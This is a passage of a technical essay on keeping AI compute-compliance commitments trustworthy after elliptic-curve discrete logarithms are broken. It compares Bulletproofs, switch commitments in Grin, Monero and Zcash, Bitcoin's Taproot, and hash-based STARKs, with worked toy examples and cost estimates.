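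The owner can also prove the ranges of v and L − v together. Doubling the number of ranges adds only two points, so the combined proof takes 672 bytes instead of 1,216. The 20 quarterly proofs take 13.4 KB in total, while the commitments for a single quarter take 30 MB. One proof for all five years would take only 992 bytes, but the verifier could not check anything until the end of the fifth year. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that *Bulletproofs+*, a later version, cuts a 64-bit proof to 576 bytes. Using it would save this fleet less than 2 KB in total.

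Speed is not an obstacle either. The table compares the original measurements, made on a laptop processor slowed to 2 GHz, with measurements from two other sources. docs.rs' *bulletproofs 5.0.0* is the documentation of a faster software library, and *zk-DEAP* (2026) is a paper on adding up encrypted data.

| Source | Range | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bünz and colleagues | 32 bits | 15 ms | 2.4 ms |
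| Bünz and colleagues | 64 bits | 29 ms | 3.9 ms |
| docs.rs | 64 bits | 7.3 ms | 1.04 ms |
| *zk-DEAP* | 8 bits | 2.24 ms | 1.1 to 1.2 ms |

Two 32-bit ranges take about as much work as one 64-bit range, so the owner could make all 20 proofs in 0.15 to 0.6 seconds. The verifier could check them in less than 0.1 seconds.

### Forging a proof for 21 million hours

Suppose the fleet used 21 million accelerator-hours in one quarter, and the owner has since obtained a, the exponent in h = g^a. It can forge a proof in three steps:

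1. It picks a permitted total, such as 19 million.
2. It re-opens the quarter's commitment to that total by replacing r with r′ = r + 2,000,000/a.
3. It runs the ordinary proving software on 19 million and r′.

The same thing happens in the toy group from the previous section. Suppose the limit is 7 hours, so v and 7 − v must each fit in three bits. The commitment 16 contains 9 hours, which does not fit, and neither does 7 − 9 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11. The owner re-opens the commitment as 3 hours, with the random value 8. The verifier calculates the commitment to the remainder as 2^7 / 16 = 8, and the owner can open this as 4 hours because 2^4 × 13^(−8) is also 8 modulo 23. Both 3 and 4 fit in three bits.

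The forged proof passes every check because the owner does know an opening of C to a number below the limit, which is all the proof claims. But that number is not the one the accelerators counted. No statistical test can detect the forgery either. Since r was uniformly random, r′ is too, so the commitment and proof together have exactly the same probability distribution as those of a fleet that really ran for 19 million hours.

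The combined quarterly proof uses 129 generators besides g and h. The owner doesn't need the discrete logarithm of any of them, because each bit of 19 million is 0 or 1 and the owner computes the rest of the proof honestly. One quantum computation on h is enough for all 20 quarters, and changing the other generators would not prevent this attack. Babbush and colleagues therefore list Bulletproofs among the systems open to an on-setup attack.

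ElGamal commitments stay binding after the break date, but switching to them does not repair the proof. The second element of an ElGamal commitment has the same form as C, and a Bulletproof about that element alone would still accept 19 million. Bünz and colleagues suggest modifying an older kind of range proof to use ElGamal commitments at every step. The unmodified version takes 3.8 KB for 64 bits, and even proofs several times that size would be easy to store for 20 quarters. However, a quantum computer could read the totals from the ElGamal commitments.

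The forgery helps the owner with quarters that nobody checked before the break date, or with a later reader who has only the owner's copy of the file. It also works for any quarter that ends after the break date if the fleet still uses the same system.

### Why old proofs don't reveal the totals

A Pedersen commitment is equally consistent with every permitted total. The proof doesn't help identify the total either, because an honest prover would produce it with the same probability from any of the 20,000,001 matching openings. Even a quantum computer therefore can't use the commitment and proof to find out which permitted total was committed.

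*SoK: Stablecoins in the Quantum Era* (2026) agrees that the zero-knowledge property typically survives quantum attacks if the prover's random values are uniform. It adds that proofs made with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic need to be analyzed again for security against quantum attackers.

Software can still reveal the total. Tari Labs, which publishes tutorials on blockchain technology, describes early code for the currency Grin that hid 64 bytes of data in the random values of each proof. The data included the amount, so that users could rebuild a lost wallet. Anyone who knew the seed of the random number generator could read it. An owner might back up its quarterly totals in a similar way, but if the seed leaked 15 years later, anyone with the archived proofs could read the total in each one.

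### What a date adds

Naor, Ostrovsky and colleagues (1998) explain in *Perfect Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP Using Any One-Way Permutation* that this kind of proof keeps the prover's secret safe for ever, and that a cheating prover has to solve the problem that the proof relies on while the exchange is going on. It can be reasonable to assume that nobody will solve it in that time, even though nobody can be sure that it will never be solved.

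A compute compliance record gives an attacker much longer than that. If the designers publish g and h in January 2030, an attacker can start work on them that day. Even the slowest machine in the earlier comparison, which needs 264 days per discrete logarithm, could finish long before the owner's later proofs are due. The verifier must therefore be confident that nobody had found the exponent by the day it received the proof.

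If that condition holds, the proof still shows in 2050 what it showed on the day it arrived. A later reader who wants to rely on it needs evidence of how old both the proof and the commitments it covers are, because the owner could have added a proof recently to old commitments.

A proof with no reliable date is worth only as much as the reader's confidence that its maker lacked the exponent. Suppose a court initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the owner broke the limit, and assumes that an innocent owner can always supply a proof. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

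| Chance that the owner had the exponent when it made the proof | Chance that it broke the limit, given a valid proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the court learns nothing from the proof. After a public break, the court should assume that this row applies, because the owner could have copied or bought the exponent from someone else.

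### Whether an audit would catch the false total

To expose a false total, an auditor needs evidence held since before the break date by someone other than the owner. Asking the owner to open old daily commitments would not expose the false total, because the owner can adjust the openings to match it.

Electricity records are one candidate. At the H100's rated power of 700 watts, a million extra accelerator-hours use up to 700 megawatt-hours, about 5 per cent of what the accelerators consume in the quarter. The utility's meter would register this, but power use also varies with the kind of work. The best bound on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues found is about 6 per cent of capacity, which would be 1.3 million hours in this fleet, so an excess of one million could go undetected. Power records would be much better at showing that a fleet had run at full capacity during an agreed pause.

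Collecting a random sample of openings each quarter could detect the smaller violation. After the accelerators have published their commitments, the verifier picks 910 of the 910,000 at random, and the owner has to open them immediately. A fleet exactly at the limit averages 21.98 hours per accelerator per day, while one that used 21 million hours averages 23.08. With 910 readings between 0 and 24, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.22 hours, so the difference is about five standard errors.

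However, the sample also reveals the quarter's total to within a few per cent, and the range proof was meant to hide that total. The owner could give the openings to a third party that releases them only in a dispute. All 18,200 openings from the five years would take up about 600 KB. The third party would need to be able to prove that it had received them before the break date.

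## Grin, Monero and Zcash: currencies that hide amounts in curve-based commitments

The cryptocurrencies Grin, Monero and Zcash keep permanent public ledgers that hide amounts of money in commitments built on elliptic curves. To protect these records against the break date, their developers have all chosen much the same method. They compute the random value in each commitment from a hash that covers the amount, so that verifiers can later demand a stricter opening. Grin and Zcash use this method, and Monero's developers have built it into an upgrade that is not yet live. Accelerators could do the same without making their commitments larger, but they would have to start before the break date.

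### Forged money that nobody can see

A Grin or Monero payment is valid if its input and output commitments balance and a range proof shows that no amount is negative. An attacker who knows the discrete logarithm of h can open a commitment to one coin as a commitment to a million coins. The payment still balances, and because the amounts are hidden, nobody can add up all the coins and notice the extra ones.

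Zcash had a scare of this kind in 2026 that did not involve a quantum computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026), the Zcash team hired the researcher Taylor Hornby to look for such flaws, and on 29 May Hornby used the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to find one in Orchard, a pool of hidden money launched in 2022. One check on payments did not enforce the rule it appeared to enforce. Fixing the check could not show the developers whether anyone had already exploited the flaw, because they had no way to count the money in the pool.

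### The Mimblewimble vote of 2017

In May 2017, the developers of Mimblewimble, the design behind Grin, voted on whether hidden amounts should be perfectly binding or perfectly hiding. Andrew Poelstra of the Bitcoin company Blockstream argued for each side within four days. In *Perfectly hiding vs perfectly binding*, Poelstra (2017) first favoured binding because he wanted users to be sure that nobody had forged money or ever would, even after the cryptography was broken. He pointed out that with Pedersen commitments, forgery after such a break would be undetectable even if everyone opened their commitments, because the openings would be meaningless. He was less worried about detecting theft, because a wallet can tie a record of its own state to every payment, and its owner can later use these records to confirm that coins are missing.

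By 8 May Poelstra had changed his mind. In Mimblewimble the random value in a commitment is also the key for spending the coin, so a quantum attacker could steal any coin, and he saw little point in stopping that attacker from forging new ones. He also agreed with Peter Todd, another Bitcoin developer, that people can replace lost money but not lost privacy. Even the prospect of exposure in the far future might deter people from using the currency freely. Poelstra now called it a feature that, after a break, any commitment could be opened to any amount, because this would in effect erase all the amounts in the ledger's history, and provable deletion is rare in computer science.

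The vote was five to three for binding over hiding. Igno, Grin's pseudonymous founder, voted for hiding and did not think the cryptography was ready for a fully quantum-resistant Mimblewimble.

For a compute compliance record, Poelstra's first position is the better one. The record's random values do not unlock anything, so there is nothing to steal. The daily counts are trade secrets, and Poelstra accepted that trade secrets may need protection only for a while. Because the erased numbers are the evidence, the erasure he welcomed would mostly help an owner with something to hide.

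### How a switch commitment works

Ruffing and Malavolta noticed that a currency can change its cryptography for future payments but cannot repair entries already in its ledger. Their solution, the switch commitment, is an ElGamal pair that verifiers treat as a Pedersen commitment until they need a stricter check. Ruffing later described a variant, suggested by Pieter Wuille, that removes the need to store the extra element. He set it out in *switch commitments (again)*, a message to the Mimblewimble mailing list. Grin uses this variant, so it can adopt the stricter check later.

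It needs a third public generator, j. To commit to a number v, the user:

1. picks a random r′ and computes the ElGamal pair (g^v h^r′, j^r′);
2. hashes the pair to get a number e;
3. sets r = r′ + e and publishes C = g^v h^r.

C has the same form as any other Pedersen commitment, so it can be added to others and used with Bulletproofs. If the network later switches to the stricter rule, the user also has to reveal the ElGamal pair. The verifier hashes the pair to get e, multiplies the pair's first element by h^e, and checks that the result is C. An ElGamal pair can commit to only one number, so the user can no longer change the committed number.

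In the toy group, with g = 2, h = 13 and j = 3, suppose an accelerator ran for 9 hours and its owner picks r′ = 4. The pair is (16, 12). The toy hash is the sum of the two elements modulo 11, which is 6. Then r is 4 + 6 = 10, and the published commitment is 2^9 × 13^10, or 4 modulo 23. An owner who knows the exponent behind h can still open this as 3 hours under the old rule, with r = 3. To pass the stricter check, the owner needs an r′ that gives 3 modulo 11 when added to the hash of its own pair, and none of the 11 possible values does.

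The owner could still claim zero hours, because r′ = 8 happens to work. In a 256-bit group, a guess succeeds about once in 2^256 tries, so the search is infeasible even for a quantum computer.

The method gives up perfect hiding. In the toy case, someone who tried every r′ would learn that the commitment does not contain 3 hours. Ruling out a value in a real group would be just as infeasible, so the commitment is both hiding and binding in practice as long as nobody publishes the pair.

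### What the switch costs and when to make it

Revealing the pair exposes the amount to anyone who can compute discrete logarithms. According to Grin's documentation, users can either spend their remaining coins after the switch and risk exposing the amounts, or abandon the coins and keep the amounts secret. The amounts of coins spent before the switch stay hidden because nobody published their pairs. When Poelstra suggested in 2017 that users reveal the extra data with every payment, Ruffing objected in *Re: Hashed switch commitments* that a later quantum attacker could then read the old payments. For the same reason, a verifier of compute records should not collect the pairs until it needs them.

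The network also has to switch to the stricter check before anyone can compute the exponent. An attacker who learns the exponent first can make a commitment whose pair contains a million coins, pay for it with one coin under the old rule, and reveal the pair after the switch. The stricter check would then accept the forged coins. A reply in a Grin forum thread, *Will GRIN survive a quantum computer 51% attack?*, likewise warns that the network must switch before anyone builds a quantum computer capable of this.

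Events in December 2026 showed how hard this timing could be. Three US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography currently in use. The agencies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Stone, 2026, *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning*). The National Security Agency also published an advisory urging a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might do as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, noting that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so their appearance in the new advisory is not evidence of a new attack.

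If Valsorda is right, P-256 and Monero's curve could be broken much sooner than the estimates for quantum computers suggest, and an attacker might not need a quantum computer. Hurst thinks the question can't be settled from the public wording, but that organisations should speed up their migration either way. A regulator deciding when to demand stricter openings might have to act on similarly weak evidence.

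### Monero's counted gate

Monero currently hides the source of each payment among decoys. Its planned upgrade, FCMP++, would hide it among all the outputs (individual holdings of coins) in the ledger, and comes with a new address system called Carrot. In April, j-berman's *FCMP++ Integration Audit* (2026) requested 500 XMR (Monero's currency) for a three-phase outside audit. Also in April, according to Monero.how's *Monero Weekly Roundup* (2026), Google's new estimate made post-quantum planning urgent for Monero's researchers. In October, EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures* (2026) reported that the audit proposal still gave no activation date for the upgrade.

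The plan for a quantum attack is a one-way gate, or turnstile, which the developer jeffro256, in *Post-quantum Turnstile Design for Carrot/FCMP++ Enotes*, last revised in December 2025. At some point the network would stop accepting the old proofs, and holders could then spend their coins only by moving them through the gate into a new, quantum-resistant system. The holder of an output reveals where it is in the ledger, its amount and several secrets. The verifier then:

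1. hashes one of those secrets with the amount, the recipient's key and the type of output to recover the random value;
2. recomputes the commitment and rejects the claim if it does not match the ledger;
3. recomputes the output's public key, which must also match;
4. computes the tag that marks an output as spent, so that nobody can use the same one twice.

A quantum attacker would have to find different inputs that hash to exactly the right random value to claim a larger amount. Every amount that passes through is public, so the network could keep a running total. jeffro256 makes the total optional, but it would be a useful safeguard because a total above the number of coins Monero has ever issued would prove forgery.

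Migrating reduces holders' privacy because it reveals both the amount and the output it came from. jeffro256 expects FCMP++ to deal with most of the quantum threat to the privacy of the ledger itself, though an attacker who knows one of a wallet's addresses could still read much of its history, including incoming amounts. The gate also excludes outputs from before the upgrade and payments to old-style addresses, so their holders would have to move the coins first. Like Grin's switch, the gate works only if no quantum attacker created the outputs.

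An early draft failed for mining rewards because their commitments always use 1 as the random value, so no hash tied them to the recipient's address. jeffro256 fixed this by including the address in the calculation of the output's key. Firmware for accelerators could have a similar gap if it filled in a standard commitment for idle days. In the funding proposal *jeffro256 full-time 2026Q1*, jeffro256 reports having made the changes to Carrot that the gate requires, but the gate is still only a design.

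### Zcash's recoverable notes

Zcash calls a hidden holding of coins a note. Hopwood and Grigg (2025), in *Orchard Quantum Recoverability*, point out that adopting quantum-resistant proofs later would not be enough to protect old notes. Even if the developers also rebuilt the ledger's tree of commitments with a suitable hash function, an attacker could open existing commitments as notes that nobody had created. The commitments therefore have to change before quantum computers can break the curve, though developers can choose a new proof system later.

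In older Orchard notes, the random value comes from hashing a secret seed and a number that identifies the note. In new notes, the hash also covers the amount, the recipient's address and another value specific to the note, so changing any of these produces a different random value. The current proof system works unchanged, and wallets need only small changes.

If quantum attacks became practical, Zcash would disable Orchard and offer a recovery protocol. A holder would use a quantum-resistant zero-knowledge proof to show that a note is in the ledger and that its random value comes from the correct hash. Unlike Monero's gate, this would keep the amounts hidden even from a quantum attacker, as long as the attacker does not know the notes' addresses. But the developers have not finished designing the protocol, and Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability* says that the new notes do not make current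 payments quantum-secure.

Zcash would have to disable Sapling, an older pool, at the same time, and any money still in it would become inaccessible. Hopwood and Grigg therefore want wallets to move all their funds into recoverable notes as soon as they can, and to do the same with any new payments that arrive in the old format.

The Orchard flaw has sped up this migration. On 28 July 2026 Zcash opened a new pool, Ironwood, which uses only recoverable notes. Orchard now allows only withdrawals, but holders may leave their money there, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade*. The move also limits the damage from any past forgery. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan* reports that the developers rely on Zcash's existing turnstile to cap the money in circulation. Amounts that cross between pools are public, so the network can prevent more money from leaving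 Orchard than went in. However, it cannot distinguish forged coins from real ones, so if any were forged, the last people to withdraw will bear the loss.

### Bitcoin's Taproot outputs

Since November 2021, Bitcoin has used a similar construction to hide the conditions for spending a coin, though its amounts are public. A Taproot output is a single curve point, Q = P × g^e, where P is a public key and e is a hash of P and a set of alternative conditions. The owner can spend the coin by signing with the private key for Q, or by revealing P and one of the conditions and meeting that condition.

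A quantum attacker could forge the signature, so Bitcoin's developers may one day disable spending by signature alone. *The Post-Quantum Security of Bitcoin's Taproot as a Commitment Scheme* (Ruffing, 2025) proves that the commitment behind the other route, which relies on hidden spending conditions, would stay secure. The paper gives upper limits on the chance that a quantum attacker, after a given number of hash evaluations, could substitute different conditions or discover the hidden ones. The proof makes the standard assumption that the hash is an ideal random function that a quantum computer can evaluate in superposition. Bitcoin would still have to add post-quantum signatures, because a condition that required a curve signature would be no safer than the disabled route.

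This result supports the idea, shared by Grin's commitments and a compute record, that a curve point can carry a hash commitment that stays secure even when discrete logarithms can be computed. But the result does not automatically apply to either of them.

### What a compute record can copy

An accelerator could compute r by hashing a fresh secret seed together with the day's count, the date and its serial number. The example fleet's archive would stay the same size, and the quarterly Bulletproofs would work as before. After the break date, an owner asked about a particular day would have to supply the seed as well as the count, and the verifier would recompute r and C. The owner could no longer open a busy day as an idle one, so the record could still show whether the fleet had stopped during an agreed pause. The verifier should ask for a few such openings from the beginning, to check that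 the accelerators compute r this way.

The quarterly total is harder to protect. The sum of 910,000 hashed values is not itself a hash, so an owner who knew the exponent could still forge a Bulletproof about it. To settle a dispute over the total, the owner could open every daily commitment, as holders do at Monero's gate. The seeds and counts for one quarter would take about 30 MB. Opening them would show only the verifier how busy every accelerator was each day, whereas amounts revealed at Monero's gate are public. To keep the daily counts secret from the verifier too, the owner would need a quantum-resistant proof like the one Zcash plans.

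The check on the money supply has no equivalent for compute. Monero can compare the coins that pass through its gate with the coins it has issued, but nobody issues accelerator-hours. The fleet's capacity of 21.84 million hours a quarter is only an upper limit, so it can't expose an owner who cheats by claiming too few hours. Electricity records are the closest substitute, and they could miss a million unclaimed hours.

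Migration would also work differently. A currency can make anonymous users migrate because coins they leave behind become worthless. A fleet owner loses nothing when its old commitments become unreliable, and might prefer that. But a regulator knows who the owner is and can order it to commit again to all 18.25 million daily counts under a new scheme, with penalties for missing the deadline. The owner would have to show that the new commitments match the old ones, and the regulator would have to finish checking this before the break date, because afterwards the owner could make the old commitments match any numbers it liked.

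## Hash commitments with a hash-based proof

A fleet whose records never relied on elliptic curves has nothing to migrate before the break date. The accelerators can commit to their daily counts with SHA-256, and the owner can prove that a quarter's total is under the limit with a proof that also relies only on hashing. Such a proof takes up one or two megabytes, compared with 672 bytes for a Bulletproof. One processor core needs between 22 seconds and a day and a half to make it, depending on the software. Either is a small amount of computing for a fleet that needs 20 proofs in five years. The main doubt is about the theory behind the smallest proofs of this kind, because cryptographers disproved part of it in 2025. But an owner that keeps its openings can replace a doubtful proof with a stronger one.

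### A hash in place of a curve point

The accelerator puts the day's count v next to a 32-byte random value r, the date and its serial number, and publishes

C = SHA-256(v, r, date, serial number).

To open the commitment, the owner reveals v and r, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Five years of these 32-byte commitments take up 584 MB, slightly less than Pedersen commitments would. The system has no generators for an on-setup attack to target. To change a committed value from 9 hours to 3, the owner must find another random value that gives the same hash. This takes about 2^256 tries, or 2^128 steps with Grover's algorithm, for each day changed.

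An owner that had corrupted an accelerator could instead look for two openings with the same hash before publishing anything. This takes about 2^128 hashes on ordinary computers. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026) cites a quantum method that would need only about 2^85 steps but an enormous quantum memory.

A hash commitment doesn't hide the count perfectly, because it may not fit every possible count, whereas a Pedersen commitment fits them all equally well. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, there is a 37 per cent chance that no 32-byte random value makes a given false count match the published hash. A computer with no limits could therefore rule out about nine of the 24 false counts, though no real computer could finish the search. With a 64-byte random value, even the unlimited computer couldn't rule out any count, because each would have about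 2^256 matching random values, but the hashing would double.

The more serious loss is that the commitments can no longer be added together. Nobody can combine the hash of 9 hours with the hash of 1 hour to get a hash of 10, so the verifier can't compute a commitment to the fleet's total. The owner has to prove a longer statement instead, namely that it knows 910,000 counts and random values that hash to the 910,000 published commitments, and that the counts add up to at most 20 million. A good hash function has no structure that allows a shortcut, so the proof has to cover every hash.

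### From a table to a polynomial

A STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge) is a proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. The prover writes the computation as a table with one row per step, along with rules that link each row to the next.

Suppose three accelerators ran for 9, 1 and 5 hours. The running totals are 0, 9, 10 and 15, and the rule is that each total equals the previous total plus the next count. The only polynomial of degree three or less that passes through the four totals is s(x) = 2x³ − 10x² + 17x, with x = 0 for the first row. The counts lie on v(x) = 6x² − 14x + 9. The prover extends both columns by evaluating these polynomials at more points.

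A dishonest owner might change the final total from 15 to 12 and extend the column from there:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 9 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 49 | 89 | 141 | |
| True running total | 0 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 36 | 85 | 174 | 315 |
| False running total | 0 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 55 | 114 | 210 |

The false column breaks the rule at only one step in the original table, from 10 to 12, but at every step in the extension. From x = 5 to x = 6, for example, the false total rises by 59 when it should rise by 89. A few random checks of a long original table would probably miss one false entry, but a few random checks of the extended table are very likely to reveal the error. Real systems keep the numbers small by using arithmetic that wraps around.

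The proof then goes as follows:

1. The owner hashes the rows of the extended table into a Merkle tree. The root commits it to the whole table.
2. It hashes the root to get a list of random positions, as in the Fiat–Shamir heuristic.
3. It reveals the rows at those positions, with the hashes that link them to the root.
4. The verifier checks the links and the rules.

SHA-256 processes each block of input in 64 rounds. A table with one row per round would have about 58 million rows for a quarter. Checking the limit adds very little, since the owner only has to show that 20 million minus the total fits in 25 bits.

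The revealed rows could leak information about the counts. A zero-knowledge STARK prevents this by mixing random values into the table so that any small set of rows looks random.

### Testing that the columns are polynomials

The owner could still cheat by filling the extension with numbers that satisfy the rules but don't lie on any low-degree polynomial, so the verifier needs a low-degree test. The best-known test is FRI, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev designed.

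FRI folds a polynomial in half by separating its even and odd powers and combining the two parts with a random number. The true running total, separated this way, is −10x² + x(2x² + 17). With y = x² and the random number 3, the owner combines the parts into −10y + 3(2y + 17), which is −4y + 51. A second fold, with the random number 2, gives 51 + 2(−4) = 43, a constant. Each fold halves the length of the column. The owner commits to each new column with another Merkle tree before learning the next random number.

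The verifier checks the folds at random places. At x = 2 and x = −2 the original polynomial equals 10 and −90. Half their sum is −40, and half their difference, divided by 2, is 25. The folded value should therefore be −40 + 3 × 25 = 35, which matches −4y + 51 at y = 4. If a column is far from every low-degree polynomial, folding it down to a constant will almost certainly fail some of these checks.

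The folding resembles the halving in a Bulletproof, but it uses Merkle roots instead of curve points, so its security doesn't depend on the discrete logarithm problem.

### How many spot checks are enough

If a column differs from every low-degree polynomial in a fraction δ of its places, one check misses the problem with a probability of about 1 − δ. The table may have hundreds of columns, and to save work the owner tests a random combination of them. This is safe only if a bad column can't disappear in the mixture. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, study the property that rules this out, known as a proximity gap. If enough of the combinations f + zg of two columns are close to a low-degree polynomial, then f and g are both close to one. (A Reed–Solomon code is the set of all columns that lie exactly on a low-degree polynomial.)

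The size of a proof depends on the largest δ the theory covers. For a table extended to twice its length, mathematicians have proved proximity gaps up to δ = 0.29, a limit called the Johnson radius. Each check then misses with probability 0.71 and adds half a bit of security. Many designers relied on a conjecture that the gaps persist almost to δ = 0.5, the code's "capacity", where each check adds a full bit. If the target is 128 bits and the prover solves a small hash puzzle that provides 16 of them, the proof needs 112 checks under the conjecture and 224 without it.

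The conjecture is false. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several versions of it, including ones behind FRI and the newer tests STIR and WHIR. *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) showed what this means for proofs that use small number systems. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for a type of code that practical provers use. The counterexample lies close to capacity, at a distance that shrinks slowly as the table grows. The question remains open between the Johnson radius and that region. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a prize for settling it, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) describes what remains to be solved.

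Other recent results may make proofs smaller without the conjecture. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves proximity gaps up to capacity for a related code that bundles several values into one symbol. In the standard analysis, the random combination also loses security as the columns get longer, and the loss is 27 bits for an extended column of 2^27 entries. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (November 2026) describes another way to combine columns that avoids this loss.

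For a record that has to last 20 years, the owner should use the 224 checks. If a later result weakened those, the owner could make a new proof from the same openings, because a flaw in the proof does not weaken the commitments. An owner that had exceeded the limit could not use a new proof to hide it, because the commitments would still bind it to the original counts. For a Pedersen record, this repair stops working on the break date. Making a new proof requires the owner to keep its openings or leave them with a third party, and the rules should treat lost openings as a failure to comply.

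### What one quarterly proof costs

SHA-256 used to be poorly suited to such proofs, because it operates on bits while most provers work with numbers modulo a large prime. According to Ivezic, a hash of this type takes tens of thousands of constraints in these provers, while Poseidon, a hash function designed for them, takes hundreds. But cryptographers have studied Poseidon much less. In August 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, announced that the foundation was abandoning Poseidon in favour of SHA or BLAKE for Ethereum's base layer, because newer provers could handle standard hashes efficiently enough.

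One of those provers, Flock (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026), works directly on bits and proves many copies of the same small circuit at once. It proves about 42,100 SHA-256 blocks a second on one core of an Apple M4 Max, and each of the fleet's commitments fits in one block. Rothblum says this takes about 170 times as much work as computing the hashes. With systems that can prove any program, proving takes 10,000 to a million times as much work as running the program. The table applies these figures, and Flock's reported speed advantage over its rivals, to the 910,000 hashes in a quarter.

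| Prover | Time on one core |
|---|---|
| Flock | 22 seconds |
| Binius64 (also works on bits) | about 3 minutes |
| Plonky3 (works modulo a prime) | 4 to 14 minutes |
| General-purpose systems | 21 minutes to 35 hours |
| Fastest curve-based prover in the comparison | over 3 hours |

At about five US cents per core-hour, a rough cloud price, even the 35-hour proof costs less than two dollars.

The verifier may prefer to give the proof software one Merkle root instead of a list of 910,000 commitments. The proof must then also cover the tree's hashes, which take two blocks each. This triples the work and raises Flock's time to about 65 seconds. The owner of a fleet of GPUs could also run the prover on them with *flock zorch*, a GPU version that produces exactly the same output.

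Memory is a tighter constraint than time. One SHA-256 block takes about 23,000 AND operations. Storing one bit for each operation takes 2.6 GB for the quarter, and extending the data to twice its length takes more than 5 GB. An ordinary server can handle this, but less memory-efficient provers need far more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds to process 1.1 GB on a high-end server. At that rate, 2.6 GB would take 18 minutes. An owner short of memory could make 91 daily proofs, each ending in a hash commitment to that day's subtotal, and one more proof to add up the subtotals.

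With 224 checks, each revealing 5 to 10 KB of table values and hashes, a STARK for the quarter would be roughly 1.1 to 2.2 MB. All 20 STARKs would total at most 45 MB, compared with 584 MB for the commitments. They are also quick to verify. In benchmarks by Starknet, a blockchain network that uses STARKs, the general-purpose system RISC Zero verified a proof in 10 to 24 milliseconds and SP1 in 82 to 113 milliseconds, across a 2,000-fold range of task sizes. An older prover, Stone, ran out of memory on the larger tasks.

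Rothblum calls Flock a research prototype and advises against using it in production. A compute record would also need a zero-knowledge version of Flock, and Rothblum's references include recent work on adding that property to hash-based systems with little overhead. A regulator that wanted proofs today would have to use one of the slower systems.

### Hash chains and HashWires

If a trusted device already knows a number, the owner can prove an upper limit on it with almost no computation. Suppose an accelerator ran for v hours in a day. It picks a random seed, hashes it 24 − v times and signs the result, then gives the seed to the owner. For 9 hours, that means 15 hashes. To show that the accelerator ran for at most 12 hours, the owner reveals the value after three hashes, and the verifier checks that hashing it 12 more times gives the signed value. If the accelerator had run for 13 hours,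 its signed value would come after only 11 hashes, and the owner would have to find an input that hashes to the seed. The owner can overstate the hours but can't understate them, which is enough to prove an upper limit.

Large numbers need long chains, so HashWires, a design from 2021, uses a short chain for each digit. Comparing digits separately can fail. For example, 30 is more than 25, but its last digit is smaller. HashWires therefore has the device also commit to 29, whose digits are both at least as large as the matching digits of 25. A few extra numbers of this kind cover every possible limit, and a proof takes a few hundred bytes.

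Hash chains, like hash commitments, can't be added together to give a commitment to the sum. HashWires can therefore prove the fleet's total only if a single trusted meter receives every accelerator's count, and the owner may control that meter.

It is enough for rules about individual accelerators. Suppose each accelerator may run for 2,000 of the 2,184 hours in a quarter. When the quarter ends, each one signs a single chain, the owner reveals 32 bytes per accelerator (320 KB in all), and the verifier computes 184 hashes for each. The hashing takes less than a second for the whole fleet. The individual limits add up to the same 20 million hours, but the rule is much less flexible. A fleet that ran half its accelerators continuously and switched off the rest would break it despite using only 10.9 million hours.

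### Google's proof and its wrapper

Google used a hash commitment with a hash-based proof when it withheld its circuits for breaking secp256k1. Babbush and colleagues published a SHA-256 hash of each circuit. They then proved that each circuit stayed within stated limits on qubits and gates and added curve points correctly on 9,024 random inputs. A circuit that failed on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have had about one chance in 2^130 of passing.

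The proof covers a run of a simulator program inside SP1. SP1 records the state of a simulated processor at every step, cuts the record into pieces of about four million instructions and makes a STARK for each. It then makes further STARKs to prove that the earlier ones are valid, until one is left.

SP1's STARKs are not zero-knowledge, so Google wrapped the last one in a Groth16 proof. Groth16 proofs are zero-knowledge and only a few hundred bytes long, but they rely on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge Google's proof, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge.

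This hardly matters for a one-off announcement, but an owner that wrapped its quarterly proofs the same way and kept only the wrapped versions would have a record no more durable than one made with Bulletproofs. The owner therefore has to archive the unwrapped STARK. If that STARK isn't zero-knowledge, anyone who reads the archive might learn something about the daily counts. The owner could use a zero-knowledge STARK from the start, or give the verifier the wrapped proof and leave the unwrapped one under seal with a third party.

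About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, which presented a forged proof for a circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google's program did not check a circuit's operation codes, and an invalid code made the simulator carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also accepted gates that used one qubit as both input and output, which real quantum hardware doesn't allow. Google patched the program, and the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims.

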